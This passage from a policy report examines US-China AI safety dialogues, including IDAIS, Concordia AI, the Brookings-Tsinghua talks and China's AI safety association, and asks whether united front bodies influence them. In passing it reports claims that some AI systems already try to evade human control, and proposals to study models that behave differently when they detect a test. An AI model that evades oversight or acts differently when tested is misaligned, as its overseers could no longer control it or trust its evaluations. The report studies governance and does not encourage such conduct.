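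The meetings in China had local partners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, was the partner for the Beijing meeting. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* says the academy's main contribution to AI safety is probably promoting international cooperation. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting. The Venice and London dialogues had Western partners, the Berggruen Institute and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says that Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum, took a delegation to see Yao and other experts at Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting.

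After agreeing on their statements in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented them to senior Chinese officials and company executives. FAR.AI's announcement of the Beijing meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". It names one executive, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, but none of the officials. Officials can easily express enthusiasm to foreign guests, so it would be more useful to know which ministries or Party departments they came from. A science ministry and a united front department would have different reasons to attend.

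The share of signatories working at institutions in China rose from four of 19 in 2023 to 15 of 32 in 2025. The statement agreed in Beijing contains the red lines and the proposal to restrict market access, which are among the strongest demands in the series. This suggests that the growing Chinese presence has not made the group more cautious, but the comparison with the other statements is rough because the subjects changed from meeting to meeting.

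### Ties to the united front

The evidence is fairly clear that IDAIS is not subordinate to a united front organ. Its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, is an American charity, and no united front organ appears as a supervisor or partner in the published accounts of the meetings. The Chinese partners belong to a system in which Party committees have united front duties towards their own staff, but those duties give the committees no authority over the Safe AI Forum.

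There is no evidence of tasking either. Grant records show that American foundations paid for the work, but not who paid each bill. For example, IDAIS's account of the Beijing meeting, held at the Aman Summer Palace, doesn't mention who covered the cost. If a Chinese institute paid, that would be normal hospitality from a partner, but payment by a united front department would need an explanation.

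Affiliation is harder to rule out. Some of the Chinese participants have ties to the state. In a study of China's AI safety association, Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Fu Ying as a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. So the dialogues have reached people with access to the government, which is one of the purposes of a Track II meeting. But the foreign ministry and the State Council are not united front organs.

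The Shanghai signatories also included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the full version of the IAPS study, describes as a think tank within the industry ministry. Working there gave them a reason to be careful about what they signed, but they still signed a statement that some AI systems already try to get around human control.

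The lists of signatories include no CPPCC seats or posts in the Western Returned Scholars Association, but they might omit such positions because scientists usually sign with their academic titles. Some of the Chinese participants are eminent enough that holding one would be no surprise, and it would be very weak evidence of why they came.

Concordia AI is harder to judge than IDAIS, whose American charity status and grants help settle the matter. The term "social enterprise" describes an organisation's purpose, not its legal form. Concordia's registration would show whether an outside authority supervises it, and its accounts would show who pays for its work. Without these records, there is no comparable evidence for Concordia.

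No known source shows a united front organ directing either body. This finding is based on published accounts of the two organisations, not on a systematic check of Chinese registration files or CPPCC lists. It is stronger for IDAIS than for Concordia, because IDAIS's organiser has a public legal status and known donors.

### Concordia AI's American visits

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. The organisation publishes an English-language newsletter on AI safety in China and holds events that bring Chinese and foreign researchers together. Its recorded part in IDAIS is small. Tse signed the 2025 Shanghai statement but none of the three before it.

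Concordia holds its own forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event with strong government support. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, its newsletter issue on the 2025 conference, notes that Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. At the 2024 forum, according to Concordia AI, Dawn Song of Berkeley explained how easily an attacker can defeat existing safety methods, then joined a discussion with the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety team for large models. Another speaker suggested spending 10 per cent of AI research effort on safety, well below the third that IDAIS had asked for. For a foreign researcher who wants to discuss AI safety with Chinese colleagues, Concordia's forums are a more direct route than CAST's, where the subject barely appeared.

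Politico reported on 18 November 2026 that a Concordia delegation had been talking to American AI companies, and Maxwell (2026) summarised the report in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* for the San Francisco news site SFist. In October the delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. It also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind had previously joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment.

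Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia's international work, said the talks covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown in developing more powerful systems. According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

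Concordia can answer the second question from experience, because it works with Chinese researchers and can point to what they publish. The first question is about what the Chinese government would do, and Concordia cannot commit the government to anything. An engineer at OpenAI might still take a hopeful reply as a hint from Beijing, much as American visitors once accepted reassurance about China's "peaceful rise" from people they thought were insiders. There is no evidence that Concordia has any connection with intelligence work. The problem is that only a small group of leaders could answer the first question reliably, and they may not have decided.

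There is also reason to doubt that Beijing would agree. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) sees little in current relations to encourage a country to slow down. It reports that in July China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union. Yet China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 British summit and has held official AI safety talks with Washington. A government can set up its own organisation and still take part in such talks, and China's new organisation might even give it somewhere to negotiate limits.

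The visits came at a tense time. That July, Chinese technology companies had refused to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, presents the refusal as a sign of Beijing's growing caution. By November, Maxwell writes, the United States and nine allies had agreed to secure their AI supply chains against China, and Washington was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. A small organisation that could still get a meeting at OpenAI was useful to people on both sides, and probably also to officials who wanted to know the other side's thinking.

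### Working within the Party's limits

An organisation with its office in Beijing must stay within limits the Party sets, whatever its members believe. Concordia needs official goodwill to hold a forum at a conference that the premier opens. Its staff live in China or travel there often, and the professors who speak at its events work for state universities. No official has to tell any of them to avoid a subject if they can guess which subjects would end the invitations. If Brady is right that the Party prefers guidance to orders, the lack of a written instruction would be weak evidence that the Party has no influence over them.

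The best evidence for this argument is what the IDAIS statements leave out. The Beijing red lines cover rogue AI systems, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not mass surveillance or censorship. The London statement is about attacks by non-state actors, which both governments can safely oppose, whereas American complaints about China mostly concern state-sponsored hacking. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Chinese participants are free to discuss risks the Party also worries about, and that foreigners who attend help give China a reputation for responsibility.

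Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. The series exists to discuss extreme risks, so its organisers would probably have chosen loss of control and biological weapons whatever the participants' nationalities. A meeting that needs everyone's signature also tends to avoid subjects that would make many participants leave. American participants face limits too, and nobody from the Pentagon signed a promise to slow down military AI. But the sceptic could also be right. The organisers may have picked the subjects for their importance, and the Chinese participants may still have been unable to add others.

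A second worry is the effect of the talks in America. If researchers at OpenAI come to believe that China would match a slowdown, they may press their company to accept one. If Beijing then did not keep its side, Chinese developers would have time to catch up. Well-meaning people could contribute to this without anyone having told them to.

The organisers can answer that the registration, safety cases and independent audits proposed in the statements would apply to Chinese developers as well as American ones. The London proposal on open-weight models might even restrict Chinese companies more. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all release such models, and American businesses increasingly use them, according to a Reuters report that Maxwell cites. Someone trying to hold back only the American industry would have had little reason to ask for delays on open-weight models.

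The Venice proposals on verification also partly address the second worry. A slowdown that neither side could check would favour whichever side cheated. The signatories wanted methods for states to test each other's claims, and suggested building some of them into the chips used for advanced AI. American companies design many of those chips, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to distrust that idea.

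This answer is good but incomplete, because people risk little by signing a demand that no government is about to adopt. The statements would be more convincing if the companies they affect had signed them, but each signature commits only the person who signed. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a co-founder of StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody on the first four lists signed as an employee of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. On the American side, someone from Anthropic signed twice, but nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

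Influence may run towards Beijing as well. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, Zhang says many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS statements as a credible reference when drawing up policy. As one of the conveners, he has an interest in saying so, and the quotation doesn't include an example of a rule that changed as a result. But if he is partly right, the dialogues have brought foreign scientists' ideas into Chinese policymaking, which is roughly what the dialogues' American donors were funding them to do.

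### Where the statements go further than Beijing

On the general danger of AI, the dialogues' statements often look like official Chinese texts, as one would expect if the dialogues simply repeated the Party's message. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official Chinese remarks compiled by the American research institute MIRI, quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations telling the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The July edition adds a 2026 speech in which Xi warned about loss of control and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. MIRI chose these remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are probably not a balanced sample.

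The two sets of texts differ more in the practical details. The comparison below uses the IDAIS statements, the remarks in MIRI's collection and the security passage in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

| Issue | IDAIS statements | Official Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| A system that escapes control | Shut it down immediately, with every copy (2023) | Keep a "stop button" (2023) and "forestall loss of control" (2026) |
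| Release of advanced models | Developers make a safety case first (2024); governments can require a delay (2026) | "Explore tiered and category-based management" (2026) |
| Checking that others comply | International audits, and in time checks on other states' training runs (2024) | Technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response (2026) |
| Enforcement between countries | Access to global markets depends on meeting a common standard (2024) | A "consensus-based" global framework (2026) |

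The official passages and IDAIS differ most on who should do the checking. The passages would let each government build its own monitoring system and leave the rest to agreement between states. IDAIS calls for outsiders to judge whether a country's rules are good enough, with a commercial penalty if they are not. China could easily see that as interference, and the United States might not like it either.

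The official texts also put more weight on development. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls for promoting AI "while ensuring safety, reliability, controllability and fairness in the process". A developer could accept that wording and still release a new model immediately, whereas the London proposal might delay the release of a model with advanced hacking abilities.

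The type of document explains some of the difference. Diplomats prefer language that many governments can accept, and the details of testing normally belong in domestic regulations, so a vague declaration does not prove that Beijing rejects stricter rules. Beijing may have left the question open deliberately. The chair's statement from July 2026 also warns that frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure, as the London signatories had three months earlier. They may have influenced it, but by July many others were raising the same concern.

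## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and China's AI safety association

Two other channels are closer to the Chinese government than IDAIS, which mainly brings together scientists. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for about seven years. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions, has presented itself since February 2025 as the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Former diplomats and state institutes play a large part in both, so foreign guests can expect the Chinese participants to stay fairly close to official policy, whether or not united front bodies have taken any interest in them.

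### Seven years of talks with Tsinghua

Two American participants, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, describe the dialogue in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast they recorded at a United Nations conference. Hass directs Brookings' China centre, and Edelman heads a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Edelman had just shared a stage with Xiao Qian, their Chinese counterpart. Credits published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy list Xiao as executive producer of a podcast it makes.

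Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. Neither wants AI to cause an accidental war. Both also worry that terrorists or other non-state groups could use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons, a threat they can discuss without accusing each other.

Edelman says the participants explore ideas, and governments can deny any connection with the results. Officials have little time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they hope outsiders will do that work. He thinks an unofficial dialogue may come up with better ideas than an official one, but he doesn't think it can claim better access.

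The dialogue produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that a Chinese think tank published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community had really formed. A Chinese official who promises to improve AI *anquan* may mean censorship or network security, while an American listener thinks of a model that escapes human control.

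It is harder to tell what the dialogue has changed. Hass says progress has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and others that moved things forward quickly. Neither he nor Edelman names an official decision that came out of it. Edelman considers it significant that people in Beijing now say AI is moving too fast for their own government to keep up. That is useful to know, but an American could probably have heard it outside the dialogue.

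### Former diplomats on both sides

The Chinese side's link to the foreign ministry is public. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister among the IDAIS signatories, leads the Tsinghua centre. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), describes her as one of the highest-ranking women in the ministry's history. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe and controllable.

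Fu is also honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the coming official talks, says the foreign ministry depends heavily on experts at this institute and others like it because it lacks the staff to assess advanced AI itself. The ministry can therefore let these experts know what it would like foreigners to hear, and the experts can shape the ministry's views on AI.

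This is a documented affiliation with the foreign ministry, which is not a united front organ. It is also not evidence of tasking, since a retired diplomat may know the official line well and still speak without instructions. The American side includes former officials as well. Hass worked on an earlier state visit by Xi, and Edelman has served in government. Track II organisers want former officials because they know which officials to contact afterwards.

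### How the safety association came about

Singer and colleagues based their account of CnAISDA on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They describe its founders as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until officials adopt it.

Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s. In 2021, a science ministry advisory body chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. But regulators were more concerned about politically sensitive content, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI mostly require tests for that.

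At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which China attended, Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute, giving the scientists a model to copy. At a conference in Beijing the following June, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese equivalent. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not specify which risks it meant.

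Competing institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a national network, but no official announcement came for months. When the American government convened an international network of safety institutes that November, China was not among its ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or China had not been ready. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris.

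The rival bids and the long delay look more like ordinary bureaucratic competition than a plan by a single organ. The account may flatter the founders a little, since people who help build an institution tend to remember their own part favorably. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and that concern about catastrophe came second. The same body could serve both the founders' aims and the government's.

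### Its members and its backing

DigiChina counted eight member institutions at the launch: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two think tanks under the industry ministry. Several had already worked with IDAIS. The association's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, but it named no director.

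The oddest member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, one of the ministry's think tanks, which has done little international work on AI policy. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, and offers testing and other services to the defence industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent developers' interests.

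The association's name shows the same balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The difference may be meant to suit each audience, but officials in Beijing are also used to hearing the two goals together, since balancing development and security is one of Xi's main themes.

Fu wrote that the association had government support, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this. Neither statement identifies a body that supervises the association. None of the published accounts connects CnAISDA with the United Front Work Department. The Chinese Academy of Sciences does united front work on Mattis's broad reading, so at least one CnAISDA member has a tie of sorts to that work. But the academy is so large that almost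 nothing can be inferred from this about a group of AI researchers in one of its institutes.

A charter or registration file naming a supervising body would settle whether CnAISDA is subordinate to another organization. Until one appears, it is reasonable to call CnAISDA state-backed and leave its exact legal status open.

### The World AI Conference and afterwards

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai every July, is both a trade fair and a diplomatic event. It used to be almost entirely domestic, but more foreigners came in 2025, and CnAISDA took the opportunity to hold several well-attended panels with Chinese and foreign experts. Speakers discussed how countries could verify one another's promises about AI and what might go wrong when many AI agents interact. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

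The association also reissued its voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the original version in December 2024. The new version emphasized advanced risks and international cooperation slightly more, but DeepSeek did not sign it. By then, none of the Chinese companies that had joined a similar international pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit had kept it, and compliance among companies elsewhere was uneven.

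The most substantial work came from a member institution, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At the same conference, it published a framework for managing advanced AI risks, written with Concordia AI, and the two also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI safety institute. This work seems to be more than a diplomatic show, because outsiders can repeat the published tests and check the results.

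The Chinese government used the conference for its own purposes. Premier Li Qiang announced support there for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government released an action plan that presents China as a guide to safe AI for the rest of the world. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published a few days later, advised caution about a growing belief among Western researchers that China's views on safety were converging with their own. A visitor who attended a good panel on loss of control could easily have overestimated the topic's importance in Chinese policy, which remains focused on economic growth.

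Little of the association's work since then is documented. At its launch it had no budget or staff of its own, while its British counterpart had more than 100 people and £50 million a year, and no later account mentions either. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) is mostly about how Chinese companies cope with American chip controls. The society's briefing on the official talks still describes CnAISDA as a network that tests no models itself, though several of its members do. The briefing's hope is that the talks will lead China to concentrate testing in a few stronger members. As of late 2026, the association's best-documented work is still the Paris launch and its events in Shanghai in 2025.

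These sources are not fully independent of one another. The same people wrote the AI Frontiers article and the Carnegie study, and Asia Society's description of the association cites that study.

### How speakers can agree without the united front

Three Chinese speakers from different institutes at a dialogue might all want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, give development the same weight as safety and defend open-source models. A foreign guest might suspect that someone had coordinated them. The guest may be right, but the united front is only one of several possible coordinators, and not the most obvious one.

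The Party may influence the speakers through the universities that employ them. University presidents are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, so research priorities tend to follow national ones. A professor who belongs to the Party is also subject to its discipline and does not need a united front official to explain the Party's position. The regulations also make the university's Party committee responsible for united front work with professors who are not members. The same office may therefore pass on a message to a member as an ordinary instruction and to a non-member as "ideological guidance".

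Employers can also control staff through travel. Staff of state universities and institutes generally need permission for an official trip abroad, and an employer can refuse it without giving a reason. There is no public record of how Tsinghua or any other member of CnAISDA has used this power for an AI dialogue, but people may be careful simply because their employer has it.

China's foreign and industrial policy can explain much of what the speakers say. China has long called for the United Nations to have a central role, and CnAISDA's launch document repeats this. Defending open-source models suits Chinese industry, which has many of the leading ones. Fu defended them in a newspaper article about the launch, where she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, her fellow signatory at IDAIS. She argued that open models may be easier to misuse but that their faults are easier to find, a view many Western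 programmers share.

Censorship and fear may explain why some criticism goes unspoken in China. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet in that debate to "control, not consent". If this is correct, a Chinese guest may avoid criticising state surveillance for the same reason as everyone else in the country, so their silence reveals very little about them.

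Some of the agreement is probably sincere. Views also vary more than the imaginary panel suggests. At the 2024 conference in Shanghai, Andrew Yao said that humans would certainly "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI, a far stronger warning than any in the official declarations. Yao has a Turing Award and a public letter of praise from Xi, so he can perhaps take more risks than a junior colleague.

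Matching remarks are therefore about as likely without a united front organ as with one, and do almost nothing to show which is at work. Other evidence would be more useful:

| What to find out | Ordinary state control | A united front organ |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the talking points | A ministry or the speaker's institute | A united front department or a body it runs |
| Who asked for a report on the trip | The employer's international office or a ministry | A united front office |
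| Which speakers received guidance | All of them, Party members included | Mainly non-members and returnees |
| Whom Chinese bodies contacted later | Foreign guests with useful policy links | Mainly guests of Chinese descent, perhaps through alumni or hometown groups |

The documents for the first two rows rarely become public. A foreign organiser could collect evidence on the last row by asking guests a few months later who had contacted them. If only the ethnic Chinese guests had been invited to visit a hometown association, that would be a fairly strong sign of united front interest, but it would not show that the Chinese speakers knew about it.

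### The official dialogue

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which was set to end a two-year freeze in government talks, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In an interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he said he wanted best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

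Lower-level contacts followed in September. Early that month, the White House science adviser met China's science minister on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, as Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports. Later that month, the two governments held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

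Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI. The next exchange was to take place "in" November according to Beijing and "by" November according to Washington.

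The agendas also differed. Bessent expected to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in China's public summary. The Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 spoke to someone involved in China's negotiations, and its article *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* named three aims for the governments: to agree on what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents to report and how quickly, and give other countries more of a say.

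By 17 November the governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or when they would meet, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. A week later, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin that the talks also cover what developers must do before they release a system. The next round was still due that month, but no known report confirms that it took place.

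The published accounts mention China's foreign, commerce and science ministries but no united front organ. This is to be expected in an official negotiation, and it means the Americans at least know which government they are dealing with.

### Do unofficial talks prepare official ones?

People who take part in Track II dialogues often say that they prepare the ground for governments. Some evidence supports this. The first aim in the Chinese article, a common definition of major risk, is close to the purpose of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, and the article's author had spoken to core participants in a Track II dialogue. Edelman and Hass had also discussed hackers and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups with their Chinese colleagues, and these are now official concerns. But both governments could have learned about these dangers from the news, so the shared subjects are only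 weak evidence that the Track II discussions led to the official ones.

The unofficial dialogue evidently did not prepare officials very well for the earlier government talks. When American and Chinese diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been going for about five years. Hass nevertheless calls the official meeting "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or stopped over unrelated disputes.

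The Geneva round may still have contributed to Xi and Joe Biden's affirmation in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's briefing calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to that point. It is unclear how much either the official or the unofficial talks influenced it.

Official approval may do more to enable unofficial talks than unofficial talks do to win official approval. At a Brookings event in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Brookings fellow Kyle Chan stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China". Chinese experts with something useful to say may have been waiting for that approval. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges that need no treaty, for example on how to test models that behave differently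 when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now and preferred standards and guidelines. Engineers could do much of what Sheehan and Lewis describe if their governments allowed it.

### Those who know and those who decide

Asia Society's briefing attributes part of the difficulty to what it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know how to test an advanced model usually have little power over it, while the officials in charge lack that expertise. Even if the two presidents trusted each other completely, their agencies would struggle to turn an agreement into rules.

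China's foreign ministry can discuss principles but cannot direct the planning agency, the internet regulator, the security services or the army. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can evaluate models but has no authority to decide what counts as a national security threat. Some of the officials with the most influence over Xi's view of AI may never meet an American negotiator. Within the American government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing commercial models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. The White House removed the centre's new head in April 2026 after four days. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and his department has little background in AI.

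This gap makes people like Yao, Xue and Zeng valuable to both governments and gives the Chinese side a practical reason to send them to meetings. Asia Society considers the network around CnAISDA the most likely source of working-level expertise for the official talks and notes that American officials have barely engaged with it. Washington complicated such contact in March 2025 by placing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Conversations with the academy are still legal, but the listing will discourage cautious lawyers from approving them.

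Asia Society is watching whether Zeng joins the official Chinese team. If he or another scientist does, foreign colleagues will sometimes meet the same person as an independent researcher one month and as a government adviser the next. They would do well to ask at the start of each meeting which role the person is attending in.

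## Ways the united front system could reach an AI safety dialogue

No known source shows a united front body at work inside an AI safety dialogue, so any judgment of the risk has to rest on cases in other fields. Such a body might influence who attends, look for talent among the guests, collect technical information, report on the foreign participants, steer the dialogue's message, or use the guests' prestige in China. Using their prestige would take little more than photographs of them at the event, while secretly deciding the dialogue's conclusions would require many well-known scientists to keep quiet about it.

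### Who attends and who gets noticed

Employers have the most say over which Chinese researchers attend, because a state university or institute can refuse permission to travel. An employer's Party committee could use this power for united front purposes, for example by favouring a returnee it trusts, but there is no public record of one doing so for an AI dialogue. The nearest cases are not united front work. The China Reform Forum picked foreign guests for their influence, and in July 2026 Chinese technology companies declined to meet advisers to the US Congress. Razdan reports that the advisers arrived just as the US government was accusing a Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of misusing Anthropic's models. A company lawyer could therefore have advised against the meeting without instructions from Beijing.

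Delegates are also chosen for practical reasons, such as speaking good English or already having a visa. An organiser who invites people by name can watch for substitutions. If an expert on testing models drops out a week before the meeting and the institute sends an administrator instead, the organiser can reasonably ask why, though the expert may be ill.

There is strong evidence that the united front system seeks scientific talent, but none of it comes from an AI safety dialogue. Some overseas associations refer scientists to Chinese institutions under contract, and Jinan University's centre identified chip engineers worth winning over. A centre like Jinan's is probably best placed to do the same with AI researchers, since it has the staff and the method.

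Conversation over dinner at a dialogue can reveal things that such a centre couldn't learn from a list of publications, such as whether someone is unhappy at work or has elderly parents in Nanjing. A dialogue would not add much to what the centre could find online about prominent researchers. The signatories of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), for example, are on the public record and include well-known Turing Award winners. The younger guests who draft the text, and whose names appear nowhere, may have the most reason to be careful.

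Most approaches to participants after a meeting will be innocent, because scientists offer each other jobs and visits at nearly every conference. An invitation from a laboratory whose director attended is ordinary. An organiser has more reason to ask questions if a hometown association contacts only the guests of Chinese descent soon afterwards.

### What participants learn about one another

A Chinese think tank representative has already used an unofficial AI dialogue to ask for a sensitive technology. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, says the representative pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed-door Track II meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore. Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had not released it to the public, and the company refused.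 American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the National Security Council reacted with alarm.

The officials may be right, but this was a request, and Anthropic could turn it down. Chinese banks presumably also have software flaws that they want to find before criminals do. If Beijing did approve the request, it more likely came from a ministry or an intelligence service than from the United Front Work Department (UFWD), whose officials would need an expert to tell them which model to ask for. The science ministry's diplomats already collect this kind of information as part of their job. At a dialogue, the warning signs are a participant repeating a question in private after an open refusal, or moving from questions about how to test a model to questions about how to build one.

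Nearly all Track II participants report back to officials, because informing governments is much of the purpose. Americans are frank about this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, who values talks with Chinese officials because they help the United States understand where China's AI is going, what its vulnerabilities are and "how to exploit" them. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay, Yaqi Li urges Washington to treat Track II research as "intelligence, not concession". Either piece would give a Chinese security official good reason to worry about what China's delegates were disclosing.

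A ministry mainly wants to know what the foreigners think about testing models, but a united front office would want the kind of notes its officials have long kept on people's families, friends and attitudes. The employer's Party committee is best placed to ask a returning delegate for such notes. The nearest case is Jinan's profiles of engineers. If the files are genuine, they are good evidence that at least one united front body keeps records of this kind on people abroad. Organisers will never see the reports, but they may notice delegates asking personal questions. A delegate who asks several guests where their parents were born could be gathering material for a file, though people who share a language also ask this as small talk.

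### What gets said, and how China uses it

China's foreign ministry is best placed to steer what Chinese participants say, because it works closely with several of the experts who attend. The closest example of secret steering is again the China Reform Forum, which Joske attributes to intelligence officers. The recent examples in AI are much more open.

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a panel on existential risk from AI. The speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), Xue said the first thing to change was the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the two countries. Beijing would welcome Americans believing this, but Xue said it under his own name, to people who knew where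 he worked, and many Western researchers say the same.

There are also covert efforts to steer the American debate over AI, but they use other means. In June OpenAI reported that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to come from China, according to The Washington Times (2026). OpenAI linked them to efforts to influence the American public, including by stirring up opposition to data centres. Such accounts work because readers don't know who is behind them, so the method isn't open to a professor who appears by name on a senator's panel.

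The same day, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to American data centres. He did not ask for an investigation of scientists' dialogues, but he cited the Sanders panel as part of his case. He called two of the four panellists "Chinese government affiliates", but his letter contains no evidence that anyone had given either of them a task.

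In a closed meeting, an organiser might notice several delegates using the same unusual phrase, or a delegate agreeing to a sentence in the evening and rejecting it the next morning without giving a reason. Both could be innocent, since colleagues read the same papers and people often change their minds overnight.

The use of foreign guests' prestige is the easiest of these routes to document, because the hosts publish the results. CAST and the host institution are best placed to use that prestige, and the closest example is the Chongqing forum, whose organisers counted their press coverage. Closed meetings can also serve this purpose. Concordia AI notes that the World AI Conference has become a hub for workshops and policy dialogues, so a foreign researcher who attends a private workshop on model testing there also adds to the attendance at a government showcase.

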